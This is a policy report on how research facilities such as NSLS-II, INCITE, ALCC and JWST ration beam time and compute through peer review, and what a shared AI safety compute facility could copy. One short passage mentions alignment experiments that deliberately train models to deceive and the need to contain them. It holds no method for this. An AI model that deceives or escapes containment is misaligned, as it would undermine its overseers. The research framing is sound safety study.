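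SSRL sets aside one to five shifts per proposal for urgent work on a few beamlines. Users usually get this time within a month on the beamlines for protein crystals. Its director can also give 6 to 18 shifts to students who need them to finish a thesis or to users who want to test a new idea. This discretionary time can't exceed 15 percent of the total.

### Free if the results are public

The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds all four of these American facilities. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions*, research is free of charge if the team intends to publish the results, but a team that wants to keep them confidential pays the full cost. For confidential research, NSLS-II charges $790 an hour in fiscal year 2026 and typically adds two hours for setup and cleanup, so an eight-hour shift costs about $7,900. The price will probably rise, because Gordon (2025),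 in *FY 2025 NSLS-II Proprietary Usage Rate Three (3) Year Phase In Approach*, told the facility on the department's behalf that, starting in fiscal year 2027, it should base the rate on its total operating budget.

At some facilities, paying users also avoid the ordinary queue. At NSLS-II, the director or an appointee decides on proprietary proposals, and approved ones get priority for beam time. At ALS, management considers proprietary proposals without peer review and typically uses the director's discretionary time for them. At SSRL, by contrast, paying users go through peer review like everyone else, can together use at most 15 percent of the beam time, and must disclose the intellectually significant results within five years.

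If a shared AI facility needed income from customers, SSRL's rules would protect safety researchers much better than NSLS-II's, which let a paying customer get ahead of a highly ranked academic team. Offering free time only to teams that publish might not suit all safety research, because some findings could be dangerous to publish and a team that withheld them would have to pay.

Under the department's definition, a user facility must also not compete with a capability that the private sector already offers. Cloud companies rent out AI chips to anyone who pays, so a public cluster that did the same would have trouble meeting this condition. It would have to provide something they don't sell, such as the ability to inspect and modify a frontier model.

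### Separate approval for hazards

A high score doesn't entitle a team to run a dangerous experiment. Under NSLS-II's *Safety and Training*, every experiment needs an approved safety form. The team should submit the form at least 30 days in advance, describing the materials, the equipment and each step of the work. Ackerman (2019), in *SAF Instructions for the NSLS-II User Guide*, told users to leave out the scientific justification, so the promise of the research doesn't affect how its hazards are judged. If the team later wants to make a change that creates a new risk, it has to go back to the safety staff first.

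ALS's *Using the ESAF Application* requires subject experts, the safety manager and a beamline staff member to review the form. The Advanced Photon Source's *Experiment Safety Overview* requires a floor coordinator to verify the hazards and the team's training and to post the signed authorisation at the beamline before the experiment can begin.

This separation would be useful at an AI facility. Alignment researchers sometimes train a model to deceive to test whether their methods can detect it. A scientific panel might rank such a project first, but other people should check that the model can't get out or do damage. Unlike a chemist's samples, the things a new model might do can't all be listed before the experiment, so safety staff would need to watch the experiment as it ran and stop it if the model did something unexpected, even if the team had changed nothing.

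### What would work on a computing cluster

Separate queues for each beamline would be hard to reproduce for AI compute. On a beamline built for protein crystals, biologists rarely compete with physicists who study magnets, because the physicists have no use for it. AI chips can serve almost any project, so alignment and capability teams would compete for the same chips unless the facility gave them separate allocations. It could assign certain machines to safety research, but managers could reassign them within a day. Rebuilding a beamline for another technique takes far longer.

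The long validity of proposals would be easier to copy. At ALS, a proposal typically stays valid for two years or until the team has used all the recommended shifts. The team must request time again in each cycle and compete with its existing score, which saves a new review but doesn't guarantee more time. On a cluster, a panel could approve a line of research once, such as a method for detecting deception, and the team could name the model it wants to test in each new request. A proposal tied to a single model could remain valid after that model was no longer relevant.

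Some alignment projects would need more certainty of access to compute, for example to follow one model through several stages of training. APS meets a similar need with "project status", which gives a team a fixed amount of time on a beamline for up to two years. The team has to show that an ordinary proposal wouldn't be enough, and the facility very rarely grants the status.

Block allocation should work well for small safety groups. Five university groups that wanted to run short experiments on the same model could write one proposal and pass hours to one another when somebody's code wasn't ready. SSRL restricts block groups to measurements with existing, standard setups. A compute cluster might similarly limit them to standard tools for examining a model's internals, and projects that needed special changes to the model would apply separately.

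Few outside users would know how to run a frontier model across thousands of chips, so most would also need help from the facility's engineers. ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble, tells users that its scientists will help with an experiment but won't carry it out for them, and that each team must bring enough people to work around the clock. It says teams that need as much support as a collaborator would give should arrange a formal collaboration beforehand. An AI facility could do the same, but a small safety group might then get that support only if an engineer was interested in its project.

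The beamline staff who help users may also compete with them for time. At NSLS-II, staff can take part in general or partner proposals, and beamline management can give them discretionary time, which the facility reviews only afterwards. At APS, beamline staff decide on staff proposals, which remain valid for five years, compared with two for general-user proposals. SSRL sets firmer limits, at 60 shifts a year for each staff scientist and 20 percent of the time on a general-user beamline. The outside panels also help limit this conflict of interest, because the staff who check an experiment's feasibility and schedule it don't set its score.

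The conflict would be much more serious at a frontier AI facility. A beamline scientist's own experiments are a small part of the beamline's work, whereas the engineers' main job would be to train the next model, on chips that outside researchers also want. A limit on staff projects wouldn't affect the training run. The engineers best able to judge whether an alignment experiment is feasible would often be the ones who lose chips if it goes ahead, so the facility would need technical reviewers from outside the training team, or at least a way to appeal the engineers' decisions.

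## How supercomputer programmes award computing time

The Department of Energy also runs user facilities where the scarce resource is computing time. Its leading machines for open science are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Researchers apply for node-hours on them as chemists apply for shifts on a beamline, and some use their hours to train AI models. These centres are therefore a closer precedent for a shared AI facility than any telescope or synchrotron.

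### Three pools on each machine

The department splits Frontier's hours into three pools. The two centres jointly run the largest, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which is open to researchers worldwide. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after the department's office for computing research, serves the department's own priorities. The centres' directors award the rest. The table draws on the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* (INCITE, 2024) and a yearly assessment by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Frontier (OLCF, 2025).

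| Pool | Share of each machine | Purpose | Who decides | Size of awards on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | up to 60 percent | High-impact research that needs a very large machine | Managers of both centres, guided by outside panels | Mostly 500,000 to 2 million node-hours |
| ALCC | 10 to 30 percent | Department priorities, national emergencies, new users | Department programme managers, advised by outside reviewers | At most 2 million node-hours |
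| Discretionary | up to 10 percent | Preparing larger proposals, new topics, the centre's partnerships | The centre's director | About 28,800 node-hours on average in 2024 |

Outside scientists review proposals for both INCITE and ALCC, but their judgement counts for more in INCITE. In ALCC, programme managers from across the Department of Energy (DOE) weigh the reviews against the department's priorities. According to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*, applicants must already have funding and must name a programme manager or sponsor, and a project without input from the sponsoring programme won't be competitive. An alignment team could therefore win INCITE time by persuading a panel of scientists, but would also need a sponsor to win ALCC time. AI safety is not among the ten research areas on the department's list, although the computing office might well support some of it.

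The division dates from 2009. Before that, INCITE had 80 percent of the hours at both centres, and the head of the Office of Science and the centre's director could each give out up to 10 percent. A review of INCITE recommended a separate selection process for the department's own high-end computing, and Helland (2009) then presented the new policy in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*. ALCC replaced the office head's reserve. Helland's examples of national needs included storm-surge calculations for the Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina. A panel that ranks by scientific merit might reject that kind of work, and if officials overruled the panel, other applicants would have less reason to trust its rankings.

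A shared AI facility would also get urgent requests, for instance from a government that wants a new model tested before its release. If the facility kept a separate pool of computing time for these requests, officials could act on them quickly without changing the ranking of research proposals.

Oak Ridge has a good record of keeping to its allocation pools. In 2024, INCITE received 61.8 percent of the time delivered on Frontier, ALCC 28.1 percent and discretionary projects 10.1 percent. The centre must report each year on whether it kept to the agreed ratio. When INCITE projects fell slightly behind in 2024, the centre changed its job priorities in October so that teams that had used up their awards could use up to 125 percent of their allocation without the usual penalty.

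The ratio hasn't always applied to Frontier, however. It returned in 2024, after the Exascale Computing Project, the department's own effort to prepare software for such machines, used Frontier for measurement and development. A similar exception would do more damage at an AI facility, because the newest chips are the ones the operator would most want for training.

### INCITE's awards for 2026

For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. It awarded time to 75 of them, or 52 percent (INCITE, 2025). The success rate for new applicants was probably lower. *OLCF User Meeting* (Bykov, 2025) reports that in the previous round all 36 requests to renew a multi-year award succeeded, compared with 45 of 110 new proposals. Applicants in that round requested about 2.4 times the available time on Frontier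 and Aurora and 6.2 times on Polaris, compared with 12.5 times on the Webb telescope. Reviewers considered 92 percent of that round's proposals meritorious, so about 50 meritorious proposals received no time.

INCITE's manager sets up panels by discipline, such as chemistry or computational biology, and adjusts their number and size to the proposals that arrive. One primary and two secondary reviewers read each proposal. The panel then meets in person, discusses every submission and settles the ratings and rankings. INCITE can be more thorough than Webb because it receives far fewer proposals. In the 2025 round, it had 146 proposals and about 100 panelists. Some proposals also go to a separate Data and AI panel, as an alignment proposal probably would.

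Experts from both centres also review each team's technical readiness. The team has to show that its code runs efficiently at the scale it proposes, preferably on the machine it is asking for. A simulation that takes 100 minutes on 1,000 nodes should ideally take 50 minutes on 2,000. If it takes 80, the larger run uses 60 percent more node-hours for the same result. Efficiency alone isn't enough to win an INCITE award. A team with a promising idea and untested code may get a small discretionary award first, to improve the code and apply again.

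The work must also need a very large machine. In its call for 2027, INCITE suggests that requests below 20 percent of the average award may belong in another programme unless the team makes a strong case. The average award on Frontier was 695,900 node-hours in 2025, so the threshold would be about 139,000. Many interpretability experiments on a finished model would probably fall below it. If a shared AI facility copied only INCITE, it would favour safety groups that train large models over those that study existing ones.

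An awards committee makes the final decision. Its members are the directors of the two centres, their directors of science, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. They start from the panels' rankings but may consider other aims, such as wider use of supercomputers by underrepresented communities. They can also reduce requests to fit in more projects. To guide these reductions, each proposal includes a table that links node-hours to milestones. If a team wants 600,000 node-hours for its main simulation and 300,000 for a follow-up, the committee can grant the 600,000 and the team can still produce a complete result. Applicants see the reviewers' reports but not the ratings or rankings, and an appeal can succeed only if there was a procedural or clerical error.

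INCITE also commits 10 percent of allocatable time to an early-career track for researchers who earned their doctorate within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews, but the managers consider the good ones separately, so a newcomer doesn't have to outrank an established group. The track produced 14 awards for 2026. Newcomers get much less help at NSLS-II, where being new counts only when the decision is close.

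Two other rules would suit small safety groups. Companies that want to keep their results confidential pay the full cost but go through the same peer review as everyone else, so they can't buy priority. Each project also gets a consultant, who usually has a doctorate and supports four or five projects. This means a team doesn't have to find an engineer interested in its work, as it might under ESRF's rules.

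AI projects do well in this system. The ten awards that INCITE highlighted for 2026 include a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for materials science. None of the ten is about AI safety. An alignment team would have to convince reviewers that its work mattered as much as the highlighted research on HIV or fusion power.

The timetable would also be a problem for such a team. INCITE accepted proposals for 2027 from April 8 to June 15, 2026, and access starts in January. If the next call follows the same schedule, a team that had its idea in July 2026 couldn't start until January 2028. It would do better to ask for discretionary time, which the centres grant all year.

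### Taking back unused hours

Applicants have good reasons to ask for more time than they need. The hours are free to anyone who publishes, and a simulation that runs out of time halfway may be worthless. INCITE keeps no hours in reserve after making its awards, so a team can't count on getting more later. Applicants who expect the committee to trim requests will also be tempted to add a margin.

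Reviewers check whether requests are reasonable, and the benchmarks make padding easier to spot. For 2026–27, the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* also limits each project to 2 million node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of ALCC's total there. Reviewers will still miss some padding, and honest plans sometimes go wrong, so both programmes take hours back during the year.

ALCC's awards run from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2027. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets two dates for reductions:

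| Date | Share of the award used | Reduction in the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2026 | under 10 percent | 25 percent |
| November 1, 2026 | 10 to 25 percent | 15 percent |
| March 1, 2027 | under 25 percent | 50 percent |
| March 1, 2027 | 25 to 50 percent | 25 percent |

For example, a team that has used 80,000 of its million node-hours by November loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000. If it has used 180,000 in total by March, it loses half of the remaining 590,000, leaving 295,000 for the last four months. Teams get a warning two weeks before each date and can request an exemption, which the department considers case by case.

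The thresholds are rather abrupt. Suppose another team's allocation is still the full million node-hours in March, and it has used 240,000. It would lose 380,000 of the remaining 760,000. If it ran 11,000 node-hours of pointless jobs the day before the cut, it would pass the 25 percent mark and lose only about 187,000. A smoother scale, on which the loss shrank gradually as use increased, would remove most of the incentive to run such jobs.

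The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) leaves more room for judgement in its rules for INCITE projects. Under its *Pullback Policy*, a project that has used less than a third of its award by September 1 may lose up to half of the remaining balance, and one that has used less than 10 percent may lose up to three quarters. The centre discusses each case with the project team.

Programmes can also deal with unused time by awarding more hours than the machine can supply. Oak Ridge kept Summit, an older machine, running through most of 2024 and over-allocated its time, at about 150 percent by its own figure, to keep it busy. Even so, user jobs filled only 73 percent of the available node-hours.

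A shared AI facility would need some rule of this kind, but under ALCC's, alignment teams could easily lose computing time because of other people's delays. A team might win a million accelerator-hours in July to study a model that the facility expects to finish in the autumn. If training overruns until March, the team will have used nothing, and the two reductions will have cut its award to 375,000. The facility should probably count the time to each reduction from the day the team gets the model.

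ALCC redistributes the unused hours it recovers to other ALCC projects. If a facility instead took unused hours from safety groups and gave them to its own training runs, its managers would gain whenever a safety project was delayed. Giving the hours to other safety projects would avoid this.

### Public compute for AI research

Governments have also begun to offer compute specifically for AI research. ALCF lists the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, among the routes to Argonne's machines. When the pilot opened in January 2024, its first call for proposals was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This came close to prioritising safety research, although "safe, secure and trustworthy" also covers subjects such as privacy and bias.

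Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips. In 2023 the British government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the resource. This arrangement needs no review panel, but it does little for alignment researchers outside the institute.

In 2025, EuroHPC, through which the European Union and its partner countries buy and share supercomputers, opened separate application routes for companies developing AI, with quicker decisions on small requests than on large ones. A frontier facility could also decide small requests faster. A team that wants to run a two-day test on a finished model shouldn't have to wait through the months of review needed for a request to train a new one.

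### Neutral operators with small machines

The supercomputer centres show that peer review can ration compute, the resource that alignment researchers need. But their managers have much less reason than AI companies do to keep it for themselves. Although the laboratories use some discretionary time, within the 10 percent limit, for their own projects and partnerships, neither has a product to train. Providing outside teams with computing time is part of a centre's job, even when an award reaches a million node-hours on Frontier.

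This is probably why INCITE's awards committee can consist of the operators' own managers without doing much harm. At a frontier AI facility, the managers who award time might also be behind schedule on a training run. They could accept the panels' ranking but still reduce every safety award, saying that the facility was oversubscribed. To prevent this, the facility would have to fix the total computing time for outside research before the round, or let outsiders decide on the cuts.

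The order in which jobs run could also cause problems. An INCITE award gives a team a number of hours, but its jobs still wait in a queue. Oak Ridge gives priority to jobs that use at least 20 percent of the machine's nodes, since smaller computers can't run them. In 2024 such jobs accounted for nearly 58 percent of the node-hours used on Frontier, against a target of 35 percent. On an AI cluster, the largest jobs would be training runs, so the same rule would leave small alignment experiments waiting.

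The other big difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic have far more computing power than a supercomputer like Frontier. Oak Ridge used 9,604 of Frontier's nodes for a benchmark run in 2024. According to OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, each node has four GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, so the run used about 38,400. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic probably more than a million. OpenAI's figure is 44 times the number of GPUs in the Frontier run, and the gap in computing power is larger because Frontier's GPUs are older and slower at AI work than H100s.

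The average INCITE award on Frontier in 2025 was about 2.8 million accelerator-hours. OpenAI's fleet could supply that in less than two hours, and all of INCITE's Frontier awards for the year in under four days. The gap has probably grown since. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts of data-centre capacity which implied that both companies' computing power would grow roughly another fourfold during the year. If a shared facility grew nearly as fast, a safety programme with a fixed number of hours would soon have only a small share of its capacity, whereas a programme with a percentage, like INCITE, would grow with the facility.

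Public supercomputers can support a lot of alignment research, especially on models whose weights anyone can download. But an ordinary award is probably far too small to repeat a frontier training run and test whether a safety method still works at that scale. The facility that Juijn and colleagues propose would be large enough. A quarter of its yearly compute would be roughly twice the total that the Frontier supercomputer made available in 2024.

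At INCITE's average award size, that quarter would be enough for about 250 projects a year, more than three times as many as INCITE approved for 2026. INCITE's procedure could probably handle that many with more panels. But there may not be enough capable safety groups to fill 250 places, so the facility might have to make fewer and much larger awards.

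## How well peer review selects proposals, and at what cost

The case for peer-reviewed allocation assumes that reviewers ration scarce time acceptably. Testing this assumption requires knowing whether reviewers agree with one another, whether they favour some applicants for reasons unrelated to the science, whether the proposals they choose turn out to be the best, and whether the result justifies the work. The evidence on agreement is the strongest, because an observatory can measure it from its reviewers' grades.

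### How far reviewers agree

*Peer-review under review* (Patat, 2018) analysed about 15,000 proposals that ESO received over eight years. More than 500 referees gave them over 140,000 grades before their panels met. An ESO panel has six members, who typically read about 70 proposals each and grade them at home from 1 (best) to 5, without seeing one another's grades.

On average, 34 percent of the proposals in one referee's top quarter were also in a second referee's top quarter, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. About 18 percent were in the second referee's bottom quarter. In the middle of the ranking, agreement was barely better than chance.

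To estimate how much a whole panel improves on this, Patat assumed that each proposal has a true grade, meaning the average that a very large number of referees would give it. Each referee's grade is then the true grade plus a random error. The model fitted the data best when the errors varied 1.7 times as much as the true grades, so a single opinion contains more noise than information. Averaging the grades of N referees divides the typical error by the square root of N. With six referees it falls from 1.7 to about 0.7 times the spread of the true grades, and halving it again would take 24. The model predicts how often two separate panels would choose the same proposals:

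| Referees on each panel | Share of one panel's top quarter that is also in the other's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent |
| 3 | 45 percent |
| 6 | 54 percent |
| 10 | 62 percent |
| 20 | 70 percent |
| 100 | 86 percent |

The model predicts well where it can be checked against data. When Patat split real panels into two groups of three, the two groups agreed on 43 percent of the proposals in the top quarter, close to the 45 percent the model predicted.

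Experiments in machine learning, the field that would supply many of a shared AI facility's reviewers, gave similar results. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees independently review the same sample of papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, each chose 25 to 29 papers for special presentation, and only three papers were chosen by both.

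Telescope referees don't recognise a small group of obvious winners either. Patat's groups of three referees agreed on only 22 percent of the proposals they ranked in the top tenth, against 10 percent by chance. This matters for the Webb telescope, which accepted about 9 percent of proposals in Cycle 5. By contrast, if two panels of six could each accept half of the proposals, Patat's model implies that they would agree on about 71 percent of the winners.

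Panels rarely make very large mistakes. In the model, when a proposal truly belongs in the top quarter, a panel of six ranks it there 64 percent of the time and in the bottom quarter only 1 percent of the time. But averaging removes only errors that differ between referees. If all six undervalue an unfamiliar method, their average grade will be too low, and the model will include that shared bias in the true grade.

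Patat's figures cover only the grades from before the meeting. Discussion can correct a mistake that averaging can't, for instance when one member knows that the data a team wants already exist, but it can also spread a mistake through the whole panel. Tremblay, who sat on one of Webb's first panels, writes in *The JWST Cycle 1 TAC was great* that by the time the panel meets, most members have half forgotten the proposals they aren't presenting, so they tend to follow the reviewer who is. A good proposal may therefore fail because its presenter was tired.

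On Tremblay's panel, the average grades of the proposals just above and just below the cutoff differed by 0.10. In Patat's data, the typical error of a six-person average was 0.23. The two numbers come from different telescopes, and discussion may have made the Webb grades more accurate. Still, the panel's grades hardly show that one of those proposals was better than the other.

### Bias and anonymous proposals

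Random errors should roughly even out for an astronomer who applies many times, but bias affects the same people in every round. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that men had a higher success rate than women in each of 11 consecutive rounds at the Hubble Space Telescope. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports that, overall, 23.5 percent of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 18.6 percent of those led by women.

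Other observatories had similar gaps. *Gender Systematics in Telescope Time Allocation at ESO* (Patat, 2016) reports success rates of 22 percent for men and 16 percent for women. Seniority explained slightly less than half of this gap. More of the men were senior, and professional astronomers succeeded 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent for postdoctoral researchers and 13.2 percent for students. If seniority had been the only cause, men would have succeeded 22.1 percent of the time and women 19.3 percent. At XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope in orbit, seniority explained much less. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) covers 10,579 proposals from two decades and concludes that men were 5 to 15 percent more likely to benefit from the selection, with only about one percentage point of that due to experience.

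STScI, which selects proposals for both Hubble and Webb, first tried making the lead investigator's name less prominent, but nothing changed. It then invited two social scientists, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, to observe the panels. They found no gender bias in the grades reviewers submitted before the meeting, but the usual gender gap appeared in the final results. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that almost half of the discussions had turned to the people behind the proposal. In that round, at least, the bias seems to have entered during the panel discussions, which were meant to improve the ranking.

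In 2018 Hubble therefore introduced dual-anonymous review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal and applicants don't know who reviewed it. Applicants have to write about their own earlier work as if it were somebody else's. A "leveler" attends each panel and intervenes if members start guessing who the applicants are. As at Webb, the panel learns about the teams' expertise only after ranking the proposals. It can then flag a team that clearly couldn't do the work, but it can't replace that team's proposal with another.

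In the first anonymous round, women won 12 awards from 138 proposals (8.7 percent) and men won 28 from 351 (8.0 percent). In the comparable part of the previous round, the rates were 13 percent for women and 24 percent for men. The numbers are small, and one fewer award for women would have made the rates in the anonymous round equal. The results over three rounds are more convincing. Berkowitz reports that the gender gap shrank from about five percentage points to one, and that the share of winning proposals from people who had never led a successful one rose from around 5 percent to 30 percent.

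*Picture an Astronomer* (2025) describes Hubble's gender gap as effectively removed. That may be too strong, since *ESA Science Programme Missions* notes that men again did better in Cycles 27 to 29. Webb has no record from before anonymous review, so nobody can compare its results before and after the change. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz report that 111 of Webb's 240 successful lead investigators in Cycle 5 were leading a Webb project for the first time, but many astronomers are bound to be newcomers on a telescope that has operated only since 2022. *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space* summarises an analysis of Webb's first three rounds, which found progress on bias by gender, institution and country, but also signs that the gender gap might be returning.

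Some astronomers objected that a team's record is useful evidence, and senior men were especially likely to say so when STScI consulted Hubble's users. A team that has analysed similar data five times will probably do better than one that never has. Hubble's expertise check is meant to catch the worst cases, and in the first round it raised no concerns about any highly ranked team. But the check only covers whether a team is capable of the work, so a team likely to do it exceptionally well gets no credit for that. Berkowitz points out that publication records would eventually show whether the new winners deliver.

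Anonymity would be harder to maintain at a shared AI facility, because reviewers could often identify an alignment group from its method. Even at ALMA, reviewers can sometimes tell who the proposers are. But an anonymity rule would still give a panel chair grounds to stop a discussion about whether a famous laboratory deserves more chips. The facility would also need to know who would handle a frontier model, but it could check this after the ranking, as Hubble does with proposers' expertise.

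### Whether the best proposals win

Even reviewers who agree perfectly could choose badly. Their choices are hard to test because a rejected telescope proposal usually produces no data, so nobody knows what the observations would have shown. The best evidence comes from peer review of research grants and conference papers.

In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Li and Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the publications and citations that the projects produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. This relationship held after they accounted for the investigator's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that wasn't obvious from the applicants' records. This is probably the strongest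 evidence in favour of peer review, and it also suggests that hiding those records from reviewers would do less harm to selection.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then looked only at the 102,740 grants in those data that had scored in the top 20 percent, and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly. The two results are compatible, because a score can separate good proposals from mediocre ones without separating excellent ones from good ones. An agency that funds one proposal in ten mostly has to choose between the excellent and the good.

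The 2014 NeurIPS experiment allowed a rarer test, covering rejected papers as well as accepted ones, because many of the rejected papers eventually appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers for seven years and found, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), that rejected papers with better scores received more citations, but that scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

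There is also evidence that reviewers penalise new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a medical school and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. They measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the literature. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own speciality, perhaps because experts notice more flaws. Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals scored lower because they went to harsher reviewers. The lower scores may still have been justified, because novel projects may also fail more often.

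Tremblay worries about the opposite mistake, that a heavily oversubscribed panel will reject useful incremental work as "not exciting enough". Safety research needs a lot of such work. Repeating a known test for deception on a larger model may be a team's best use of a million accelerator-hours, but it would look dull next to a new theory. A facility could tell reviewers to grade proposals on how much the results would change a decision about a model, rather than on originality.

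The premise therefore holds in a fairly weak form. Panels keep out poor proposals and choose among strong ones somewhat better than chance. That is acceptable if the facility can support most of the strong proposals. If it can support only a tenth of its applicants, luck will decide many awards, and it would be unwise to let a safety project that matters for a particular model depend on a single round.

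### What a round costs

Applicants probably do most of the work in a round. If each of Webb's 2,930 Cycle 5 proposals took its team 40 hours, writing them took about 117,000 hours. If each valid proposal had five reviewers who spent half an hour apiece, their reading took about 7,100 hours. The 191 discussion panelists then met for four days, which adds at most about 6,100 hours at eight hours a day. The 40 hours are a guess, but writing takes more time than reviewing as long as the average proposal takes more than about four and a half hours to write.

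Under these assumptions the round took about 65 working years, or $13 million at $100 an hour. Webb cost about $10 billion, or $500 million a year if it operates for 20 years, so the selection would cost less than 3 percent of the value of the time it distributes. A modest improvement over choosing at random would justify that cost. Meeting in person costs more. Tremblay, who prefers to meet online, had heard that each of ALMA's in-person meetings cost more than a million euros.

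The same calculation is less reassuring for a shared AI facility. A quarter of the compute in the plan by Juijn and colleagues would support about 250 projects a year at the average size of an INCITE award. If one proposal in ten succeeded, researchers would have to write 2,500. At 80 hours each, that is 200,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 100 people. Their time would cost about €20 million, less than 1 percent of the annual cost of that quarter of the facility, but alignment researchers are scarcer than money. If one proposal in two succeeded, the writing would occupy 20 people for a year. Asking for a short preliminary application first, and full proposals only from teams with a realistic chance, would save researchers more time than any change to the panels.

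### The surge at Webb

The work grows with the number of proposals, and at Webb that number has risen quickly. For Cycle 6, which closed on October 1, 2026, STScI's *JWST Observer News* reports 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours. The telescope offers 7,700, so the oversubscription is 18. These are the numbers at submission for the past three rounds:

| Round | Proposals | Increase on previous round | Hours requested | Oversubscription |
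|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 4 | 2,377 | 23 percent | about 78,000 | about 9 |
| Cycle 5 | 2,935 | 23 percent | 101,751 | 13 |
| Cycle 6 | 3,639 | 24 percent | 138,460 | 18 |

The earlier figures come from STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) and *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* (2025). The number of requests has grown, and so has their average size, from about 33 hours per proposal in Cycle 4 to 38 in Cycle 6.

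There is no direct evidence that AI writing tools caused the increase. The number of proposals grew at almost the same rate in all three rounds, although the tools improved greatly in that time. STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals* reports that almost 17 percent more scientists led proposals in Cycle 5 than in the round before. This accounts for most of that round's increase, since the number of proposals per leader rose by only about 5 or 6 percent. Some of the new leaders may have applied because of AI, and others may have used it to submit an extra proposal, but the published numbers don't show whether this happened.

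Under its *JWST Key Policies*, STScI permits AI-written text if applicants name the program and its version, give the date and time, and explain how they used it. Failing to disclose this or citing papers that don't exist leads to disqualification. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality. The rule on false references is easy to enforce, since anyone can look a paper up, but the disclosure rule depends largely on honesty, because a careful applicant can edit generated text so that nobody recognises it as AI-written.

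STScI also prohibits near-identical proposals from one team in the same round. This prevents the crudest kind of mass submission, but AI could still help a team write ten distinct proposals, which a rule against duplicates would allow and which would each need reviewers.

To cope with the number of proposals, STScI has cut back on discussion. According to its *JWST New Features and Updates*, most requests for 20 to 50 hours now go to external reviewers who never meet, as requests for up to 20 hours already did. Together, requests in these two size ranges should receive about 43 percent of the telescope's time in Cycle 6. STScI has also warned lead investigators that they may have to review proposals in the next round or nominate a colleague to do so. It is thus moving toward the distributed review that ALMA adopted under similar pressure.

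### AI reviewers and limits on submissions

If AI makes proposals easier to write, it might also make them easier to review. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents score a telescope proposal, combine their reports and check them for errors. The system identified accepted Hubble proposals with 87 percent accuracy.

The test was much easier than a real panel's job. Observatories keep rejected proposals secret, so Wang and colleagues made substitutes by taking the abstracts of accepted proposals, deleting sentences, shuffling the rest and replacing precise numbers with vague words. The test therefore showed that the system could distinguish intact abstracts from garbled ones, whereas a Webb panel has to choose between very good proposals. Wang and colleagues also report that acceptance rose by 66 percent after an AI agent revised the drafts,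 but the system that accepted the revised drafts had also written the comments that guided the revisions.

In an ESO pilot, ChatGPT was of little use for scoring or polishing five real proposals. The pilot used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, so its results are weak evidence of what AI reviewers could do now. A convincing test would give a current model the complete proposals from a past round, including the rejected ones, and measure whether it agrees with a panel as closely as a second panel would. Observatories have the data to run this test privately.

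An AI facility that used its own model to review proposals would also be letting that model help decide which researchers could look for faults in it or its successors. Human reviewers should make those decisions, even if AI checks the calculations.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more limited role for AI. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2021. Reviewing them took about 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per review. Some conferences have responded by capping papers per author or restricting people who have never published at a major venue. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these limits with a model that reproduces the disagreement in the two NeurIPS experiments.

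A restriction on new authors, modelled on one the ICLR conference has announced for 2027, saved only about 4 percent of the reviewing hours. Authors who had just entered the field made up 29 percent of the author pool but led 76 percent of the papers the restriction blocked. A stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24 percent of the hours but kept out about 6 percent of the best papers. A rule based on past success would be especially harmful at a shared AI facility, where many safety groups would be new.

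Under their alternative, an AI check removes about 200 of every 1,000 papers for bad writing or basic errors, without judging the ideas. Other submitters then rank short, standardised summaries of the remaining 800 in sets of ten, with 20 people ranking each summary. Only the 300 highest-ranked papers get three full reviews, and the conference accepts 245. In the simulation, this took 3.4 hours per paper instead of six. It accepted 95.5 percent of the papers that belonged between the top 3 and top 10 percent, compared with 74 percent under the present system.

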